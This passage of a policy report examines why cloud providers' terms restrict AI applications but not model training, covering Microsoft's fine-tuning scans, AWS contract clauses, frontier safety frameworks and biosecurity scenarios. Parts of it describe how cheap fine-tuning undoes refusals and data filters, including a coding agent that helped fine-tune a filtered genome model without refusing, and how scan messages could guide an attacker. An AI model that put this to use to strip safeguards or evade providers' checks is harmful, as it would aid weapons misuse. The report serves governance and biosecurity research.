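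*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as fine-tuning grows more powerful and developers get more ability out of a model by giving it more computation when it runs.

A provider that could detect training perfectly still could not tell a vaccine laboratory from a terrorist group without knowing something about the data, the finished model or the people. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" could eventually help. It uses a protected area of a chip to prove a chosen fact, such as that a developer ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model's weights. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

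### Checks in hosted fine-tuning

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself receives the training examples and keeps the finished model, so it can check both. Microsoft does this on Azure OpenAI, its service for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's documentation as of March 2025, the process works as follows:

1. The customer uploads a file of examples, and software scans it for harmful content while importing it.
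2. If the software finds harmful content above a set level of severity, the job fails. The customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories of harm, with an invitation to fix the data and try again.
3. If the data pass, Microsoft trains the model.
4. Before the customer can deploy the model, Microsoft tests it for harmful responses.

The sample failure message in the documentation names hate and unfairness, self-harm, and violence. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes how the company tests customers' finished applications for similar harms. One AI model sends prompts to the application to provoke bad answers, and another labels the answers by risk, from very low to high. The content categories are hateful speech, violence, self-harm and sexual material.

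These categories fit a pathogen model badly, though they suit a company worried about its chatbot insulting or endangering customers. A file of virus sequences and laboratory procedures contains no hateful or sexual language, and it need not mention hurting anyone. After training, the model might refuse every violent request in the test and still give expert answers about making a virus more transmissible. A cruder attacker, whose examples talk openly about killing people, would be more likely to fail the scan for violence, but would then learn from the failure message which category to work on.

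The automatic scan may also block customers who rely on the code of conduct's exception for training safety systems, because it checks content and not the customer's purpose.

AWS commits to less. Section 50.12.2 of its Service Terms allows Bedrock to use automated systems to detect harmful content, including possible violations of AWS's terms or the model maker's. The section doesn't specify whether these systems examine training examples, the finished model or only the prompts and answers when somebody uses it. The one harm it names is child sexual abuse material, which AWS may report to the authorities. Under section 1.24.1, the same systems may also apply to the AI agent that helps customers adapt models on SageMaker AI, AWS's managed training platform. That gives AWS a limited view of activity on the platform, but customers can train models there without using the agent.

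Google's safety filters for its Gemini models cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content". The last category is broader than anything in Microsoft's list and could include instructions for making a weapon. The filters check prompts and answers while a model is running, so they are better at detecting someone who uses a dangerous model than someone who trains one.

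### Powers to ask, investigate and suspend

A provider needs a right to follow up on what it notices. Section 1.3 of the AWS Service Terms requires customers to provide information or other materials related to their content when AWS reasonably asks for them "to verify your compliance with the Agreement". This requirement applies to every service, including rented accelerators. Newly trained weights probably count as the customer's content, so AWS could ask what a model is for, what data went into it and how the customer tested it.

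But nothing in the agreement forbids training a dangerous model, so a tenant could reasonably refuse to hand over safety tests that no term requires. AWS might reply that it was checking for illegal activity, but it would need some reason to suspect any. If AWS adopted a clause on dangerous training, section 1.3 would let it ask about compliance, so it would not need a separate power to inspect.

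The Responsible AI Policy's duty to disclose intended uses is wider, because AWS can ask about them without pointing to a possible breach. AWS may also investigate violations of the policy. But probably neither power covers rented accelerators, where AWS can observe the least directly.

AWS could also question customers before training starts. New accounts generally have low limits on accelerators, so AWS could ask everyone who requests a higher limit what they plan to train. A lie would breach the contract, because Section 1.5 requires the information that customers submit through the AWS website to be accurate, complete and not misleading, and gives requests for higher usage limits as an example. Unlike most of the detection methods, this could reach a customer who wants only eight chips for a weekend. It would not stop a determined liar, but it would give AWS clear grounds to act if it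 discovered the lie.

Under Section 1.4, if AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law, infringes somebody's rights or violates a material term, it notifies the customer, who has two business days to remove the content or disable access to it. After that, AWS may do so itself, and may suspend the services if removal isn't possible. If AWS sent a notice on a Friday evening, the customer would have until Tuesday evening, long enough to complete the 48-hour run twice.

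AWS can skip the wait if the content is illegal, may threaten its services or is the subject of a government order. Section 1.4 doesn't cover a dangerous biology model that is legal and violates no term, so AWS would probably have to use its separate power to suspend customers who pose a security risk.

Some of AWS's promises limit what it can look at. Under section 50.12.4, AWS will not access or use a model that a customer has customised on Bedrock except as necessary to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. An employee would have no right to open a model just because they wondered whether it was dangerous. AWS has a better argument for automated tests, because section 50.12.2 describes abuse detection as part of providing Bedrock, though the customer could answer that the service worked without the tests.

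AWS promises in its Customer Agreement to tell the customer about a legal demand unless the law or a binding order forbids it. Government investigators who wanted to examine a model without the customer knowing would therefore need an order that also imposed secrecy.

Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a provider to cut off an account, since it controls the hardware, but impossible, without seeing the customer's code or data, to block one model and leave the rest of the account running. A provider that suspects one of a customer's 20 projects, for example, would have to stop all of them or persuade the customer to cooperate.

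A cloud provider could also make large training runs impossible on some of its machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes grouping chips into small pods and limiting the speed of connections between pods, so that they can't share training updates fast enough to work on one large model. A provider could rent these pods to customers it hasn't checked thoroughly. The eight-chip run would fit inside a single pod, so the restriction would not affect it.

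### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call*, reported that Israel's military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

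The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages between employees. Smith said they had not looked at the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A provider can therefore find enough evidence to act against a powerful customer without reading the customer's files.

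But Microsoft probably would not have discovered the surveillance by itself. In May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review had found no evidence of the ministry breaking its terms. The billing records showed a customer storing a great deal of data, which is not suspicious in itself, and only journalists with sources inside the unit could explain what the data were. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had drawn on information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A provider would probably need a similar tip to learn of a dangerous training run, perhaps from one of the tenant's employees. Once Microsoft had the evidence, it also had a rule against mass surveillance to enforce, whereas a provider with evidence of a dangerous but legal training run might have no rule against it.

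The suspension came too late to keep the recordings within Microsoft's reach. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Model weights are far easier to move than an archive of phone calls. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A tenant could copy that in under three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

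## Why the terms target applications and not model development

The hyperscalers rarely explain why their terms leave something out. The best evidence of their reasons is what they and their trade associations told the US government in 2024, and the safety rules they have written for their own models. These documents support some explanations well, but others rest only on incentives and timing.

### Confidentiality

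When the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, it received 522 comments, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Several trade associations objected that providers don't know what their customers are training. One of them, SIIA, had already told BIS in a comment on export controls that providers "generally do not have access to this information", partly because customers' content is encrypted (*Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule*, 2024). SIIA added that customers usually consider their training data and methods commercially sensitive and have legitimate reasons to keep them secret, even from the provider. The US-China Business Council thought it "extremely unlikely" that customers would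 hand over such details for a report to the government.

Eleven associations made a similar case in a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies. They warned that requiring reports on large AI models would undermine trust in American providers, and asked the department to cover those reports in a separate rule.

AWS and Microsoft also filed their own comments. AWS argued that the proposal could drive customers to "foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and to less secure machines on their own premises (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Both companies were responding to the whole proposal,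 including its identity checks, so their comments are weaker evidence about training than the associations' letters.

The associations were lobbying, and they overstated how little providers know. Providers generally can't read a tenant's code or data, but they can estimate how much computing the tenant uses. BSA, another software industry group, suggested requiring reports only when a foreign customer uses "a very large, and defined, amount of training compute", such as 10²⁶ FLOP. That would work only if providers can tell roughly when a customer has reached that amount. The suggestion also shows that the industry did not oppose every rule about training.

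Confidentiality is a good reason for a provider not to inspect a customer's model, but a clause on model training need not involve inspection. It could require customers to test their most capable models and keep the results. AWS already bans cryptocurrency mining on machines its staff can't access, and Microsoft requires customers to test applications built on its AI services but doesn't monitor the testing.

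The industry's main legal objection doesn't rule out such a clause either. SIIA (2024) argued that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what cloud companies may disclose about their customers. But a customer that promises its provider it will run safety tests isn't disclosing anything to the government. The Act also allows a provider to disclose a customer's records with the customer's consent, which a contract could require.

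The fear of losing customers is harder to dismiss. If AWS alone required safety tests, a developer who disliked the requirement could rent from another provider. SIIA asked BIS to apply any restrictions equally to American and foreign providers, which suggests that its members worried about competition as well as their customers' secrets.

### Who answers for a model

The trade associations also argued that providers should not be the ones who have to report. SIIA wanted customers to submit any information about their models, because providers can't see what customers are doing. It pointed out that under BIS's own advice, the user, not the cloud provider, is the exporter when the user sends the results of its computing abroad.

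Lawmakers have mostly assigned responsibility the same way. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 put safety duties on the company that develops a model. An analysis of SB 53 for a committee of the California Assembly (2025) describes an amendment requiring developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. A cloud provider can also shut down a model on its machines, but the amendment gave the duty to disclose to developers.

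Microsoft divides responsibility according to the service it sells. For finished products such as Copilot, it accepts operational responsibility for everything from the model to its safety systems. On its Azure AI platform, it shares responsibility with the customer for designing and tuning the model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) calls governance "a shared responsibility across the AI value chain", a phrase that doesn't settle who must test a model that a customer trains from scratch.

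The distinction affects how Microsoft reviews its own work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a review of "sensitive uses", such as systems that could cause serious injury or affect somebody's access to healthcare. Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 30% were systems it was building for particular customers. So specialists at Microsoft may review a diagnostic model that a hospital hires the company to build, but if the hospital's own engineers train the same model on rented Azure machines, Microsoft only supplies the machines.

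Companies don't always place responsibility on the developer, though. Google, which develops models as well as renting out machines, argued in a March 2025 policy paper that the businesses deploying a model "will often be best placed to understand the risks of downstream uses", as quoted in EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. That is often true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But combined with SIIA's position, it leaves the cloud company relying on the developer to manage the risks, and the developer relying on whoever uses the model. Somebody who trains a pathogen model for private use is both the developer and the user, and has no reason to police themselves.

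The belief that developers are responsible for their models explains the terms fairly well. It fits what the industry told the government and how Microsoft organises its reviews. The laws give providers a reason to leave the terms as they are, but can't be the original cause, because AWS last revised its Acceptable Use Policy in 2021, before any of the laws existed.

### The safety rules for the providers' own models

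Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will test its most capable models and what it will do if one proves dangerous. Microsoft's framework grew out of voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made in May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul. Amazon describes its framework as consistent with those commitments. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework a few days before the commitments were made.

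| | Amazon (February 2025) | Google (version 3.1, April 2026) | Microsoft (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models that Amazon develops | Written to guide Google's own development and deployment | Microsoft's own frontier models, and others' models that it substantially fine-tunes |
| Testing | During training and before deployment | Early-warning tests and wider risk assessments | During and after pretraining, after later training and before deployment |
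| If the danger is too great | No deployment until safeguards work | Safeguards, with a Google DeepMind forum approving releases | A pause in development and deployment |
| Models that tenants train | Not covered | Not the stated purpose | Not covered |

Amazon tests its models for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could guide somebody without expertise to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, beyond what they could manage with publicly available research and tools. Amazon then won't deploy the model without adequate safeguards, but it doesn't promise to stop developing the model and could keep it for internal use.

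Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) goes further. Microsoft first runs general tests of abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier-level abilities, the company then examines it for specific dangers, partly by fine-tuning it to see how capable it can become. It rates the model's risk from low to critical, and must reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before release. If it can't, it will pause development and deployment. Microsoft also tracks manipulation and loss of human control, but is still working out how to test for them and what level of risk to accept.

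Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches these levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Its Launch Review forum approves its model releases, according to Google (2026). A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on Google's internal judgment.

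A company can therefore have different rules for two identical training runs. Suppose Microsoft and a tenant each pretrain a model using 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same Azure data centre. Microsoft's run is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Microsoft must test its own model at four points, but its framework doesn't require anyone to test the tenant's model.

Other companies' models are mostly outside these frameworks too, even when a hyperscaler hosts them. In May 2026, Microsoft's catalogue included xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's framework covers a model like these only if Microsoft itself fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The eight-chip, 48-hour run described earlier uses about one six-thousandth of that compute,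 so it wouldn't trigger these tests even if Microsoft's own staff ran it.

VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft checks some hosted models for malware, backdoors and tampering, and that it tested DeepSeek R1 for safety. Microsoft still tells customers to decide for themselves whether to trust a model's maker. Amazon trains its own models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, but that doesn't help if a customer brings another company's weights.

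Extending these frameworks to tenants would help, but perhaps only modestly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises several companies' frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, for having "weak teeth". It finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

### Abilities that nobody knows in advance

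A provider can't easily ban dangerous models if nobody knows which models will be dangerous. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement for a summit in Britain, Amazon called measuring frontier models' abilities "an evolving science" and argued that a more capable model isn't necessarily riskier. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the Commerce Department had provided no workable standard for deciding which training runs to report.

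Uncertainty about what a model will be able to do is a serious problem for an outright ban, because a tenant could break the rule by accident and learn of it only when the finished model was tested. But the hyperscalers face the same uncertainty about their own models, and they deal with it by testing during training and again before release. They could require tenants to do the same without having to predict any model's capabilities.

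Uncertainty also doesn't explain why the terms don't forbid deliberate attempts. A customer who collects laboratory protocols and fine-tunes a biology model to make a virus more transmissible knows what the model is for. The provider could prohibit the attempt even though it may fail, just as Microsoft prohibits writing malware for an active campaign whether or not the malware works.

### Harm that people can see

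Providers have the clearest legal and reputational reasons to act when somebody uses their services to do visible harm. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers already have legal duties to detect and report images of child sexual abuse, and that laws against terrorism may require them to restrict harmful content. A company that ignores a known abuse image on its servers faces penalties and bad publicity. Providers have less reason to act on an unreleased model, because it has not yet harmed anyone.

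Amazon's enforcement also depends partly on complaints. In its 2023 statement, the company described a Trust & Safety team that investigates reports from third parties. Someone who receives a fraudulent email can report where it came from, but outsiders have nothing to report about a training run unless an employee tells them about it.

As well as studying its models' abilities, Microsoft prohibits customers from using its generative AI to manipulate people because, according to its framework, risks from persuasion "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts". This is a sensible reason to restrict uses, since the same model might help a charity write an appeal or help a fraudster deceive pensioners.

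CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, made a related argument to the Commerce Department. It pointed to criminals who had used Meta's Llama 2 for malicious hacking. They hadn't needed to pretrain a model, so CSET argued that the government might catch more misuse by watching where people deploy models. CSET asked the department to explain more clearly how training leads to attacks if it wanted to keep its focus on training.

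This argument is much stronger for fraud and hacking than for pathogen design. Hackers who run a model on a cloud server may leave traces there, and providers can sometimes stop an attack in progress. Someone designing a pathogen can do the harmful part away from the cloud, so the provider's last chance to intervene may be during training.

The visibility of harms explains much of what the lists contain, but not everything they omit. An engineered epidemic traced to a model trained on AWS would bring Amazon more lawsuits and hostile attention than spam would, yet AWS's general policies don't mention biological weapons. Providers seem to have written rules mainly about harms they had already dealt with or that regulators had already raised. This inference fits the dates and contents of the lists better than the idea that providers ranked harms by severity.

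### The largest customers

Hyperscalers have financial reasons not to upset AI developers. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% (roughly $280 billion) of the $625 billion its commercial customers had committed to spend. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years to April 2036. That averages $11 billion a year, or about 9% of AWS's 2025 sales of $129 billion.

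The providers also own parts of these customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in April 2026 it announced $5 billion more, with up to another $20 billion to follow. Google also owns shares in Anthropic. If Microsoft suspended an OpenAI training run, it could lose money both as OpenAI's supplier and as one of its owners.

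These interests probably make providers slower to act against a large developer, but they don't explain the published terms very well. The biggest developers negotiate their own contracts, so AWS could add a training clause for customers who sign up online and leave it out of Anthropic's agreement. A duty to test would also add little work for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both already test their frontier models. It would mostly inconvenience developers who would otherwise skip the tests, and they are unlikely to be the customers paying billions.

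The timing also weakens this explanation, because AWS published its current Acceptable Use Policy in 2021, two years before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. The investment might explain why AWS hasn't added a training clause since then, but not why AWS left one out in the first place.

### Rivals who rent from each other

All three hyperscalers build AI models and also rent machines to companies that build competing ones. If Google cited safety to stop a customer from training a model that would have competed with Gemini, people would reasonably question Google's motives.

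Competition authorities have worried about this mixture of roles, though not specifically about safety terms. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They warned that the deals could affect other developers' access to computing, make it harder for the partners to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lack. In July 2025, an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the authority consider using its stronger powers over AWS and Microsoft.

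The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, asked the Federal Trade Commission whether a company that sells every layer of AI computing would let customers run another company's model on its own machines. Hyperscalers offer a growing number of rival models, which suggests that they usually want this business. But a broadly worded safety clause would give them a respectable excuse to refuse it.

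Heim and colleagues expect stricter oversight of computing to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would concern only the few customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Most businesses that rent from a cloud would not be affected, but those few customers would include the companies most likely to compete with Google's and Microsoft's own models.

Requiring safety tests could cause trouble even if the provider never stopped a training run. If a tenant had to show Microsoft how well its unreleased model could find software flaws or carry out scientific research, Microsoft would learn a lot about a competitor's next product. The tenant might accept the test but insist on sending the results to someone else, such as a government institute.

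The hyperscalers' lawyers have plausibly considered accusations of this kind, but there is little direct evidence that this is why the terms omit training. All three companies limit the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, for openly commercial reasons, so fear of such accusations hasn't stopped them from restricting rivals in other ways. They might see a difference between protecting their own products and telling a customer what it may build from its own data. Google's exception for competing models trained on its managed platform roughly fits this distinction.

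### If a law required a training clause

The best-supported explanations are that providers want to protect customers' confidentiality and that they regard developers as responsible for their own models. The industry has publicly argued for both positions, and both fit how the companies behave. The focus on visible harm explains most of what the lists contain. The financial and competitive explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly that the incentives exist.

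A law would affect these reasons differently. If every cloud provider had to include the same testing requirement in its terms, a developer couldn't avoid it by moving from AWS to Azure. Developers could still move to foreign providers or buy their own chips, so AWS's warning would still be partly true, particularly if the law were American and the customer were not. The law would also at least partly settle who is responsible, because the provider would have a duty of its own. A provider that broke that duty would face fines and bad publicity before anyone had misused a model.

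A legal standard would also make accusations of favouritism easier to answer, because Microsoft could show that it applied the same tests to its own models. Microsoft may welcome such a standard, since it proposed in 2023 that governments license the most capable models. But if the law left each provider to decide what counted as dangerous, every refusal would raise the same suspicion again.

Under any law, nobody would know what a new model can do before testing it, so lawmakers would have to require a procedure or forbid a purpose. Providers would also still have trouble checking compliance without seeing private code and data.

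A law could also make the financial conflict more important. At present, a provider rarely has to decide whether an important customer has trained a model unsafely, because its terms don't cover unsafe training. If a law required them to, Microsoft might have to decide whether to suspend OpenAI, which it partly owns and whose orders make up a large share of its future business.

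## What the gap means for catastrophic risk

A training clause can prevent harm only if someone would otherwise have trained a dangerous model on a cloud the clause covers, the clause makes them stop or take precautions, and nothing else would have prevented the harm. How often this happens depends on who is training what. A company carelessly pretraining a frontier model needs far more money and computing power than a group fine-tuning an open-weight model to hurt people, or a laboratory training a specialist biology model.

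### Who owns the machines

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. All except Meta are large cloud providers, though they also use much of this capacity themselves.

The companies that train the most capable models don't necessarily own the computers they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

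| Developer | Median estimate | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Mostly rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mostly its parent company's |

By these medians, the two developers that rent account for 48% of the total. The uncertainty is large (Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but frontier developers rent roughly half of the computing they use.

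### A careless developer at the frontier

The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that would take about 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates, which also put today's most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

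A developer would need about 160,000 H100s to finish such a run in 90 days. Epoch puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, 160,000 would cost $8 billion, so a newcomer is much more likely to rent them.

The final training run also accounts for only part of a developer's computing costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. A company that follows others' discoveries can spend much less. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research and development computing in a year, about $32 million of it on final runs, and used only cloud services.

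Besides money, the developer needs chips, which remain scarce, and engineers who can keep a huge cluster running. But investors have repeatedly financed new AI companies, so a well-funded newcomer that neglects safety is a realistic possibility.

A clause requiring safety tests might well change that company's behaviour, because unlike a terrorist group, it has a business to protect, and testing costs little compared with training. But a customer spending $700 million will negotiate its own contract, and customers who accept the standard terms online can rarely obtain 160,000 chips. For the largest training runs, a published clause would therefore mainly be a starting point for negotiation. A developer could ask to have it removed, but someone at the provider would have to agree.

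The clause would be more likely to apply automatically to smaller runs, perhaps those costing between $1 million and a few tens of millions. Runs in that price range will produce more capable models as compute gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year while training costs grow 3.5-fold, which implies that the cost of each operation falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, the Grok 4 run would cost about $240 million in three years, even without better training methods.

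Testing also has limits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A careless company could comply with the clause by running poor tests and learn nothing from them.

### A malicious group with an open-weight model

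*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that a small fine-tuning run can undo a chat model's refusals because the abilities are still in the weights. The researchers looked for a way to delete a dangerous ability after an evaluation had found it, without damaging useful skills or leaving attackers able to restore it. They tested existing methods on harmless stand-ins, such as recalling facts, and none met all their requirements.

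OpenAI investigated how much an attacker could gain from gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least $1 million but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants, to reduce gpt-oss's refusals almost to zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

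The biology version beat o3, OpenAI's closed model, by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the rest. On tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The extra hacking training made little difference, and no version could break through any of five simulated networks without hints.

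OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

OpenAI was judging its own release, and its researchers acknowledge limits to the study. They used a fairly small training dataset and didn't fine-tune the competing open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. They also warn against looking only at how much risk each release adds, because small improvements could add up to a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

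The result is also more than a year old. By the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026. If the lag is similar in biology, open models have probably passed ChatGPT Agent's level. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

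Open-weight models are improving at hacking too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of whether models can write working attacks on real software flaws, while the previous best open-weight model scored 24%. Closed models remained well ahead.

Where an attacker would fine-tune a model depends on its size. A small model fits on a private workstation, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. That would fill the memory of 70 H100s, and ordinary fine-tuning needs several times more memory. A group that wanted to adapt the largest open models would therefore probably rent chips. Renting 70 H100s for a weekend would cost about $6,700 at $2 per chip per hour, so money would hardly be an obstacle. The practical difficulties of making and using a biological weapon would be a much greater one.

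A clause against training dangerous models would add very little when a group wants a weapon. Training the model may already be a criminal attempt, and so a breach of the provider's ban on illegal activity. A clause would spare the provider from having to argue that point, but it won't deter people planning mass murder.

### Specialist models and missing data

Most biology models need much less computing than frontier models. Epoch AI compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, most of them from universities. Their known training compute ranges from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest biology-specific runs are about a hundredth the size of frontier runs. Epoch estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost in the high millions of dollars, though at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% of peak speed it would cost about $1.4 million.

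Suitable data is often harder to get than computing power. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) estimates that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But DeepMind trained it on a public collection of protein structures that had taken scientists decades and about $12 billion to produce.

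Some developers therefore leave hazardous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights by filtering out biology text that could be misused. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and didn't noticeably damage unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

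In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attacker who already had suitable data and the skill to use it could undo the filter for less than $100. The 300 million tokens of training involved are few compared with the 550 billion from which the models had originally learned.

Maiwald and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, removing viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at most others. The effect was greater in larger models. Yet fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and even the largest model needed at most 20 hours on a single H100, costing less than $80. By the usual formula, this fine-tuning used less than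 half a percent of the model's pretraining compute.

These tests measured how well the models predict features of viral proteins, which is a long way from making a dangerous virus. The study also gives some grounds for optimism, because the models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family. Restricting access to new hazardous data might therefore help more than filtering alone. *DETER* (2026) also explores using the hazardous data during pretraining to make the model harder to fine-tune on the same subject later.

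Undoing a filter also takes less expertise than it used to. In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to fine-tune Evo 2, an open-weight genome model. Evo 2's makers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The model got better at predicting the sequences of the human viruses it had trained on. It also improved on a small set of viruses it hadn't seen, but that result could have been chance. Righetti and colleagues consider the altered model's danger low because better public models already exist.

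Another barrier is that the models still aren't very good. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that broad biology models continue to struggle with unfamiliar cases, including the effects of viral mutations. An attacker would also have to make the pathogen in a laboratory. Righetti and colleagues want governments to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

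Specialist developers might use a hyperscaler, but many have alternatives. Maiwald and colleagues used Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and many smaller projects would need only a single workstation.

A clause could still influence scientists who mean no harm. Epoch found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its database and safeguards for 3.2%. If a university's cloud contract required an assessment before certain kinds of training, many researchers would probably do one. The clause would also cover someone who trains a pathogen model out of curiosity and breaks no law, which the current terms mostly fail to do. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

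### The case for restricting only outputs and uses

A model's weights do nothing until somebody runs them. If harm comes from how people use a model, a provider could reasonably prohibit harmful uses and leave training alone. The provider can judge a ransomware attack by what happened, but to apply a rule about training, it has to predict whether the model will cause harm. Restrictions on training also affect vaccine researchers and security specialists, who may need models with the same abilities an attacker would want.

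Companies that host models catch some misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. The report covers only cases that Anthropic detected, so it can't show how many others the company missed.

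This is a good argument for output clauses on hosted services, where the company can monitor use and close accounts. It is much weaker when the person running the model has no contract with the provider, or when the harm happens before anyone uses the finished product.

### Stolen weights and public release

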